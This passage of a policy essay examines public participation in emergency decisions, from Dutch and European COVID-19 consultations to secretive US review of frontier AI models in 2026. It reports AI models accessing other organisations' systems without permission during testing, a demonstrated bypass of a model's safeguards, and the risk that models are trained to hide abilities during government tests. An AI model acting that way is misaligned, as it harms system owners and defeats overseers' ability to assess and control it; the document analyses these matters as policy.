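Here *x*ⱼₖ is the size of effect *k*, such as the number of deaths, and βₖ is the weight people give to that effect. δⱼ is the option's appeal apart from the listed effects, and εⱼ covers whatever else influenced that person. A computer searches for the values of δ and β that make people's actual choices most probable.

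Mouter and colleagues concluded that participants found preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as attractive as preventing 168 among people over 70, a ratio of about 1.7. They based this on estimated weights, per 10,000 deaths, of −0.85 for the younger group and −0.51 for the older group. *Leaving the smart lock down together*, an early summary of the results by Mouter, Spruit and colleagues (2020), gave a ratio of about two.

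Officials would have been unwise to rely on either figure. The margins of error are so wide that the two weights could just about be equal. When the researchers analysed the samples separately, only the open sample gave more weight to younger people's deaths. The representative panel gave more weight to older people's deaths (−1.10) than to younger people's (−0.45), although the estimate for younger people was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Almost nine in ten participants came from the open sample, so the combined ratio mostly describes people who chose to visit the website.

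### What people recommended

Mouter and colleagues counted how many participants recommended each option and how many wanted the government to rule it out.

| Option | Recommended: open | Recommended: panel | Ruled out: open | Ruled out: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen contact professions | 64% | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| Reopen other businesses, except hospitality | 51% | 42% | 9% | 15% |
| Contact between close relatives | 44% | 46% | 15% | 19% |
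| Young people meet in small groups | 41% | 34% | 21% | 28% |
| Reopen hospitality and entertainment | 33% | 20% | 32% | 42% |
| Visitors in nursing and care homes | 33% | 29% | 19% | 29% |
| Lift all restrictions for immune people | 9% | 17% | 47% | 41% |
| Lift all restrictions in the north | 5% | 8% | 53% | 49% |

Reopening contact professions was the most popular option in both samples, but the panel was more cautious overall. Its members accepted an average of 28% more pressure on health care, compared with 32% in the open sample, and were about twice as likely to advise against any relaxation (10% versus 5%). The samples differed most on reopening restaurants and entertainment. Open participants were evenly split, while twice as many panel members wanted to rule it out as recommended it. A government relying only on the open website would have misjudged public opinion on one of its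 most contested decisions.

The researchers also reported little support for relaxations that would heavily overload health care. That is a generous reading, because 30% of open participants and 24% of the panel chose combinations in the highest band, above 40%.

Participants wrote more than 100,000 explanations. The researchers had time to read only those of 2,237 people, about 8% of the total, before the deadline. These contained information that officials might not have obtained otherwise. Many participants said that they or other people were already breaking the rule against contact with relatives. Others warned that hairdressers would start working in secret. Such reports are useful because estimating the effect of lifting a rule requires knowing how many people still obey it.

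Many also objected to lifting restrictions for only some groups, which they thought would divide the country. Several scientists had recommended lifting them in the north first, so the public gave fairness more weight here than some experts did.

### What officials did with the advice

On 6 May the Dutch government decided to begin by reopening contact professions, the most popular option. Mouter and colleagues write that they "do not know whether and how" their results affected the decision. The health ministry had received the draft results only two days earlier, and the government might well have chosen the same measure without them. The researchers dealt with civil servants, had no contact with parliament, and did not know whether it had received their report. Participants were promised that senior officials would see the results, but not that anyone would respond to them.

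Ministers were already reacting to public opinion in a less organised way. In March 2020 the Dutch government closed schools after protests, against the recommendation of its expert advisers. Those who protest loudest may not represent everyone else, so an organised exercise can be a better guide to public opinion. Consulting the public also need not mean ignoring experts. Only 5% of participants thought citizens' advice should count for more than experts', while 69% thought it should count for less.

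The researchers had hoped taking part would also make people more willing to accept the rules. About 60% said they had learned something about the government's choices, and 40% that they could more easily accept its decision, but only 18% expected to follow the rules more closely as a result. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, so the real effect on it could be even smaller.

### Panels that met and talked

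Anna made her choices alone and could not question an expert or hear from a nursing home resident. Several governments instead set up small panels whose members discussed the pandemic with one another.

France's prime minister asked the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly, to create a citizens' panel to follow the vaccination campaign, according to CESE's *Collectif citoyen sur la vaccination* (2021). Organisers drew 35 people by lot on 11 January 2021 and planned a first meeting five days later. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Collectif citoyen, plateforme de consultation et recommandations aux autorités* reported that they balanced the group by age, occupation and attitude to vaccination, with 17% hostile, 45% undecided and 38% in favour. Balancing by attitude is a sensible way to make sure sceptics are included, since a panel can match the population by age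 and sex and still contain nobody who doubts the policy.

The panel held seven online sessions over nine months and answered questions from the health minister and the government's vaccine strategy council (CESE's *Collectif citoyen vaccination* (2021)). But the CESE drew up its early recommendations without the panel, whose members were still hearing from experts (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Cese lance une consultation publique sur le passeport vaccinal*). An interim report was due on 23 February, more than five weeks after the first meeting. In September 2021 the prime minister, Jean Castex, told the CESE that the panel had usefully passed on citizens' concerns. His thanks are evidence that the government listened, but he did not name a decision that the panel changed.

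In the English West Midlands, 36 people met online in June and early July 2020 to advise regional leaders on recovery from the pandemic. *A regional approach to COVID-19 recovery* (Radcliffe, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) describes the panel as randomly selected, but according to *Citizens' Panel* (2020), the report by BritainThinks, the company that ran it, professional recruiters filled quotas. The quotas covered some characteristics that nobody recorded for members of national task forces, including disability, mental health, social class and being on furlough.

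Discussion changed some opinions. Panel members began by wanting to name and shame people who broke the rules, and ended with a less punitive emphasis on accountability. Their priorities became the basis of a regional "roadmap", whereas the Dutch participants could not be sure of having that much influence. However, Radcliffe and colleagues note that the roadmap deliberately specified no particular actions, so it created few commitments. The panel's remit was also limited. A separate group of business leaders, banks, unions and officials led the work on economic recovery, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's announcement *Citizens’ Panel to help guide Covid-19 recovery* (2020).

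The German state of Baden-Württemberg chose about 50 residents for its citizens' forum on COVID-19. A speaker at a state parliament hearing explained that the forum was a long-term sounding board for the government and was never meant to vote at short notice on individual regulations (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2022). The members delivered their final report to the state's premier in January 2022 and favoured compulsory vaccination, according to *Citizens' Forum on COVID-19 advocates compulsory vaccination*. That July, some of them attended the hearing as invited guests, as part of the parliament's work on preparing for future crises.

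### How much time participation needs

Emergencies leave time for public participation in decisions that take weeks, including most decisions about continuing, changing or ending a restriction, but not in decisions that take hours.

The Dutch exercise could also have been quicker. Designing it took 20 of the 27 days, and a government could do much of that work before a crisis by building the website, testing it and drafting options for restrictions it might use. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 10,000 answers for reliable estimates, and had 18,000 within two days. With the design ready, a government could probably have useful results in under a week. It would still need up-to-date estimates of each option's effects, which may be the hardest thing to produce quickly.

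Because the work was rushed, the researchers did not finish a smartphone version, and they thought its absence might have discouraged younger people. Most of the written explanations also went unread. Computers can now sort that much text far more quickly, although someone still has to check that the sorting does not leave out rare but important points.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle to consulting the public than lack of time. During the American talks about AI and encryption, the government could not have used an open website to ask people about weaknesses it was trying to hide.

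### Who was missing and who set the question

People who volunteer for a policy exercise differ from those who do not. About 80% of the open participants who stated their education had a degree, and only 2% of those who gave their age were 75 or over. When the researchers reweighted the answers by education, the same combination of relaxations still ranked first: contact professions, other businesses and contact between relatives. This suggests that the high share of graduates did not determine the result, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. For example, graduates who visited the website may have been keener to reopen than graduates who did not. The panel is a better check, and its results alone favoured a smaller combination that left out other businesses. But the panel was representative only by age and gender, and its members had already signed up to answer surveys.

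Drawing names by lot does not remove this problem. Baden-Württemberg invited 2,003 people to its forum and 258 replied, so the organisers could choose only from the 13% who were interested. They balanced the final group by age, education, gender and migration background, but could not include the views of people who ignored the letter.

Officials also had a large say in what the Dutch public could choose. They helped to draw up the options, and hospital capacity limited what participants could select. The list did not include schools or payments to people who lost income while restrictions continued. A participant who wanted to keep businesses closed and compensate their workers could only say so in writing. However, the academics did get an option added that officials had not listed, and many participants attached conditions to their choices, such as protective equipment for hairdressers.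 Mouter and colleagues suggest that a small citizens' panel could help choose the options next time and then turn the results into recommendations. This would reduce officials' control over the question but take some extra days.

A more serious worry is that large groups can outvote small ones with more at stake. The model adds up everyone's preferences, much as a cost-benefit analysis adds up money. A nursing home resident who has not seen her husband for two months counts as one participant, the same as someone who would mildly prefer to get a haircut. Very few nursing home residents are likely to have taken part. The website also showed how many households would lose income but not which ones, so participants could not choose to favour poorer families.

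The results give some reason to think that participants looked beyond their own interests. Of those who recommended nursing home visits, 71% expected no effect on their own lives. The majority also did not clearly override people in the north. Northern residents liked the idea of lifting restrictions there more than other people did, but that option was still not part of the best combination when the researchers analysed northern residents' answers alone.

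Separate results for each group help officials see when a minority disagrees. For example, women and people over 65 were more favourable to nursing home visits than others, and older people on low incomes who feared serious illness were among the most cautious about reopening. But these results leave out people who never took part. For nursing homes, officials would have needed to telephone residents and their families. They would also have needed to decide separately how long it is acceptable to keep anyone from their family, whatever the other 30,000 people preferred.

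## The US review of frontier AI models in 2026

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) in the Federal Register, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, gave American officials 60 days to design a system of pre-release review with AI developers. Under such a system, the government examines an AI model before its developer makes it available. The Dutch researchers had less than half that time. The officials finished by 1 August and gave selected companies a preview, but the public had still not seen the text four months later.

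### What the June order asks of developers

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. A model that finds flaws in software can help people defend a hospital's network or attack it. The review is supposed to give defenders a head start.

The NSA uses classified tests to measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and its director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model it is still building. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive the model early. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access. The order does not limit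 how long trusted partners can have a model before everyone else does.

An executive order binds federal agencies but does not by itself oblige private companies to act. Trump's order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing this way because the order invoked no statute that allows it. A developer may therefore legally refuse to take part, though refusing could be unwise. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, which the Center for American Progress argues made the review voluntary in name only.

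Companies had some influence before Trump signed the order. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final figure of 30 days is much closer to what they wanted than to the draft. Lobbying may not have caused the change, since Trump also wrote in the order that he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". One industry representative told Politico that the drafting had been "a mess", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

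Inside government, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the design, consulting White House advisers and the head of the national standards institute. These are sensible choices for a danger to computer networks, but departments responsible for work, health or education had no named role and could take part only "as appropriate".

In the order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These institutions probably had no part in drafting the order. In Pitkin's terms, the instruction is an attempt at substantive representation without descriptive representation. Its success depends on how many of these institutions got help.

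### Who saw the framework

The framework sets out how the review works in practice. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Officials planned to brief companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, people familiar with the plans told the news site Semafor, so even the largest developers may have had less part in writing the framework than the order envisaged. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration generally left smaller developers out of its conversations, along with open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and adapt.

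*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) states the main commercial objection in its title. Companies that know the rules can plan releases around them, while those that do not must decide whether to volunteer for a process they cannot inspect.

For now this may matter little to most small developers, because few of them build models near the frontier. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code, which would exclude open-source models from the review. But Allen works for Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing to obtain the framework's text. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.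 An allied government that wanted to test an American model could not look up whether the developer was allowed to agree.

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, according to the Center for American Progress. Some members of Congress may have had unreported private briefings. Any such briefings did not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, which wrote to Trump on 9 September to ask him to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needed full access to write good AI laws.

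The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group. Others represented renters and home buyers who face discrimination, and autistic women and nonbinary people. No trade union signed, and the closest thing to a labour group was the National Association of Voice Actors. The letter accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret, but insisted on publishing its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". It warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

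Protect Democracy requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September, and in mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself.

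On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

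- The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- For the legal authority behind it, the government pointed to a seven-page draft executive order from 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version.
- The other 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are almost all emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

The emails were sent between 25 June and 17 September, about one every three days. Officials were therefore approving who could use new models five weeks before they finished the framework. The government also said it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists. If so, organisations that already buy from the leading developers had the best chance of early access. A rural hospital that could not afford a frontier model would not have been on such a list, unless Homeland Security's separate efforts reached it.

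By early December there was no sign that the government had published the framework or that a court had ruled on its refusal.

### The September accord

Trump and six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord's name reflects Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Unlike the framework, the accord is public, because Trump posted it on his social network the same day.

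*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

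None of this is legally required. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

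Promises can acquire some legal force indirectly, because a company that announces outside audits and then skips them could face claims that it misled its customers or investors. In a November note to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these matched what they were telling Congress and regulators. The firm expected more congressional oversight after the midterm elections. But others can hold a company to a promise only if they find out it broke it, and under the accord the people best placed to find out are the company's own staff, directors and auditors. Accountability therefore depends heavily on whether the auditors are free to publish what they find, and auditors whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss have a reason to be lenient.

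The accord responded to real harm to outsiders. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. OpenAI's involved an attack on Hugging Face, a website where open-source developers share models. The companies promised to prevent their models from accessing systems in unintended ways, which serves the owners of those systems. But nobody signed on the owners' behalf, so no signatory's main interest was in asking about compensation or how soon a company must tell someone that its model has broken into their network.

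### Who the government's testers answer to

Outsiders who cannot read the framework or a company's audit could still rely on an independent government laboratory that tests the models and publishes its findings. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small unit in the Commerce Department, could fill this role. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before Trump's change of terminology. It has tested models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities, including help with building biological weapons.

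One director of the centre lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. Derek Johnson reported for CyberScoop that the next, Chris Fall, left after about three months, as the White House was giving the centre a larger role in judging frontier models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. ABC News put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

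The centre's reporting line also changed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

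Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Supporters of the move hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. A White House official said the move was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Both sides have a point. Scotland's COVID-19 advisers had trouble reaching the people they advised, and even good evidence is of little use if it doesn't reach decision-makers. SAGE also reported to the top of government, but the public could eventually read its minutes.

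The move cannot explain why the reports stopped, because they had stopped by August. White House involvement may still have played a part. Reuters reported that, about six months before October, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The centre was also never fully independent, since the president can dismiss the commerce secretary. Whether the centre publishes its results therefore matters more than whom its staff report to, because publication would let outsiders see whether the White House had overruled those results.

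### Which parts need to be secret

The case for confidentiality rests on security, speed and candour. Publishing the tests could show attackers which abilities to look for in a model and which ones the government cannot detect. Consulting the public takes time, and models improve quickly. Companies will be reluctant to describe the weaknesses of an unreleased product if competitors and criminals can soon read about them. Trump's order therefore promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

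These are good arguments for keeping some things secret, but they apply much more strongly to some of the things the government has withheld than to others. The table roughly separates the two.

| Information | Best reason for secrecy | Who could reasonably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Protects lawyers' frank advice | Everyone, as a short statement of the conclusion |
| Steps, deadlines and conditions for developers | Weak | Everyone |
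| Abilities that trigger a review | Shows rivals what worries the US | Everyone, in general terms |
| Test questions and exact thresholds | Developers could train models to pass | Cleared congressional staff and outside evaluators |
| Weaknesses found in a model | Could help attackers | The same people, then the public once they are fixed |
| Trusted partners | Exposes customer lists and possible targets | Numbers and types for everyone, names for Congress |

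The thresholds for review are the hardest part to publish. A developer that knows the exact score at which the NSA steps in might train a model to fall just below it or to hide an ability during the test. But the government could describe the abilities it tests for without revealing the details of the test. For example, it could announce that it reviews any model able to break into well-defended systems without human help. Small developers would then have a fair idea of whether to contact the NSA, and foreign spies would learn little that wasn't already obvious.

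The bank comparison supports this division. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that outside auditors need to know how bank regulators define a violation. American bank regulators do not publish their ratings of individual banks, but they do publish the rules and much of the guidance their examiners follow. ABC News draws another comparison, with the government's car crash tests, whose results are public. This comparison is weaker because a crash report does not help anyone cause a crash, while a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help someone else do the same.

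Speed is a poor reason for withholding a finished document, because publishing seven pages takes no time, unlike consulting people on a draft. The framework was 91 days old when the government refused to release it on 30 October.

The need for candour justifies protecting what companies tell the government, but not what the government asks of them. For the trusted partners, there are reasons both for and against secrecy. A customer list is a legitimate business secret, and publishing the names of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool could make them targets. But early access is valuable, and the government is helping to decide who gets it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives it to his own party before an election and withholds it from the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but while the names are secret, nobody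 outside can rule it out. Publishing the number of hospitals, banks and utilities among the partners would show whether small institutions were getting any help, without identifying any of them.

The government's reluctance to explain its legal authority is harder to defend. Officials need very little authority if taking part is truly voluntary, because anyone may agree to talk to the government, and they could explain this in a sentence. But if companies can expect to suffer for refusing, the government needs a great deal of authority, and the public has a strong interest in knowing where it comes from.

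The government says no part of the records could reasonably be separated out and released, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That may be true of some pages, and a judge could test the claim by reading the framework in private. It is much less plausible that all seven pages are too dangerous to release. The document was meant to tell companies how to take part in a voluntary programme, which officials had already described to private companies.

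Showing the sensitive parts to cleared outsiders would help, within limits. A cleared hospital security chief could notice that the framework gives hospitals too little time to install fixes. But she could not discuss it with other hospitals, and they could not tell whether she had argued their case. Clearances also take months, so the government would need to find such people before the next dangerous model arrived, much as Hallett proposed doing with a register of scientific experts.

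### When the advisers are the companies under review

COVID-19 scientists had careers and reputations at stake, and some belonged to institutions that wanted influence, but they were not selling the source of the risk. AI developers advise the government on rules for their own products, and the government would find it hard to do without that advice.

A company can give honest advice and still leave out other people's losses. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $300 million in sales and its users $200 million in lost benefits. It would also lower the chance of a $50 billion cyberattack by two percentage points, which would save the possible victims $1 billion on average. The delay would leave society $500 million better off, but the developer would lose $300 million unless it expected to pay for the damage from an attack, so it has a reason to recommend against the delay.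 These figures are invented, and if the risk were small enough, the developer would be right to object. But officials have to get their estimate of the risk largely from the developer, which would lose money from the delay.

The companies share some interests with the public. Both want to keep criminals away from the models, and a pointless delay hurts users as well as companies. But some of the companies' interests conflict with those of people who were absent. The six signatories of the accord will meet to write standards that may become law, and smaller rivals would then have to follow rules they did not help to write. Four layers of auditing are a modest expense for Google but could be a serious one for a start-up.

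Fear can distort the advice in the opposite direction. A company that needs the government's goodwill before each release may hesitate to criticise the review, even when it thinks the tests are bad or the delay is pointless. Allen accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies for limiting the use of their technology. A company that fears retaliation might well sign an accord and save any complaints for later. SAGE's participants had less to fear from ministers, and some openly disagreed with the government.

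President Joe Biden's administration had at least put outsiders on the same body as the companies. After his 2023 order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register, the Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. Thirteen of its 22 original members ran companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor, but no trade unionist. The board only gave advice, and its main product was voluntary guidance on using AI in critical infrastructure. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. The board had included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology. In September 2026 the three executives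 signed the accord at the White House, three weeks after the Center had helped lead the letter asking to read the framework.

After the accord, Trump promised wider consultation. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. That is a broader group than either the framework or the accord seems to have involved, although the published description does not mention workers. Consumer groups could use this consultation to describe harms that officials had missed, but they would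 find it much harder to suggest changes to a framework they were not allowed to read.

A government can also limit the conflict of interest by dividing the work. Companies would supply evidence about their models and correct factual mistakes. Government testers would check that evidence, and officials would decide how much risk is acceptable after hearing from both the people who might be attacked and those who would have to wait. This would cost far more than $10 million a year, because the testers would need enough staff and computing power to challenge a company's claims about its own model.

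## Limits on access to powerful AI models in 2026

In April 2026, two months before the US government's order on pre-release review, Anthropic decided on its own that one of its models was too dangerous to sell to everyone. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two newer models, and late in the year the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography. These limits were all meant to protect the public, but they also had drawbacks, many of them for people who had no part in the decisions.

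### Early access through Project Glasswing

The April model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before other developers built similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. No government ordered Anthropic to limit access, so this was not strictly an emergency measure, though Anthropic was discussing the model with American officials.

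On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It acknowledged that industries such as power, water and health care were not well represented in the first group.

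When only a few partners can have access to a model, choosing them by their reach is a sensible way to protect many people. A security fix to a widely used operating system protects every clinic that installs it, even if the clinic has no access to the model. But a hospital serving 50,000 people could never qualify by reach, even if an attack were likely and would badly harm its patients. A clinic without technical staff may also install the fix late or not at all.

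Open-source projects got less money and more work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software. Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, could apply for access through a separate scheme. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The $4 million would come to $4,000 each if divided equally among 1,000 projects.

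The model flagged 6,202 flaws in these projects as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,094 were serious. If the rest were similar, there were about 3,900 serious flaws in all. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

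The number is low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But businesses using a different Anthropic model, already on general sale, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Early warnings are most useful to organisations that can pay someone to act on them.

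People outside the programme had to wait for access. The software developer Simon Willison thought the danger might justify a huge investment, but called the lack of a general release bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners". Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations were in the programme in June, which is roughly one for every thousand if 200,000 eventually need the tools.

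In October Anthropic expanded a scheme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. For people Anthropic does not already know, applications are fairer than invitations, provided they hear about the scheme and can prove that they qualify. Anthropic's announcements about Glasswing contain no estimate of how much everyone else lost by waiting.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

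The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on 12 June. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

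The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters require no public notice or comment. They suit blocking a sale to a named buyer, because few people lose anything and secrecy may stop the buyer from finding another supplier. According to Anthropic, however, the June letter led to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

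Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order's breadth "unprecedented" and said the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. Bloomberg printed the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* In the letter, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals everywhere. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

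Few people inside government had to approve the letter either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no review across departments and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but officials can send an "is informed" letter without those departments' formal approval. The State Department would have been the obvious department to raise the letter's effects on allies.

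The law also probably does not cover ordinary use of a model. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who handles a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, clearly has the technology, but a customer who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call such use a release of technology, because the department has said that potential access does not count and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

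The government's best reply may be the risk of distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. But distillation takes a massive number of answers, so preventing it would not require cutting off someone who asks ten questions a day. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

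### Two accounts of the danger

The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards but disagreed about how much this mattered. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

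Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and some officials were already hostile to the company, so neither account settles the matter. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the government lifted its controls after the company added safeguards. Anthropic may have added them to fix a real weakness, or because it needed to offer something to end the dispute.

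A published assessment would have helped. Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on a risk evaluation. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The government does not appear to have published this evaluation or any estimate of the costs of withdrawing the models.

### Who lost access, and for how long

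Most users were without Fable 5 for about 19 days. They could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models, so the loss was probably small for many of them. It was more serious for people who defend computer networks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Rozenshtein warned that it might also shut out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

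Access returned in two stages. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees (Tech Policy Press). The approved organisations had waited about two weeks. Fable 5, the version for ordinary customers, came back five days later, on 1 July. Approving some users first is reasonable if they defend important systems, but it rewards organisations that officials already know.

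Anthropic could negotiate throughout, while users depended on courts and politicians. In a letter on 18 June, members of the House asked the department how the order would affect American competitiveness and the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler replied to another member that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary pre-release review.

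Another article in Tech Policy Press contrasts this kind of policymaking with a public process in which affected people can comment. The department could have used such a process to decide in advance when it would recall a model and which users would keep access, then applied those rules in June.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography protects things like online banking and private messages, mostly with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some systems in use, according to a joint statement Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

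The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA had made the request some weeks earlier. The NSA disputed the reports, as Barrett (2026) notes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were not publishing their methods, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

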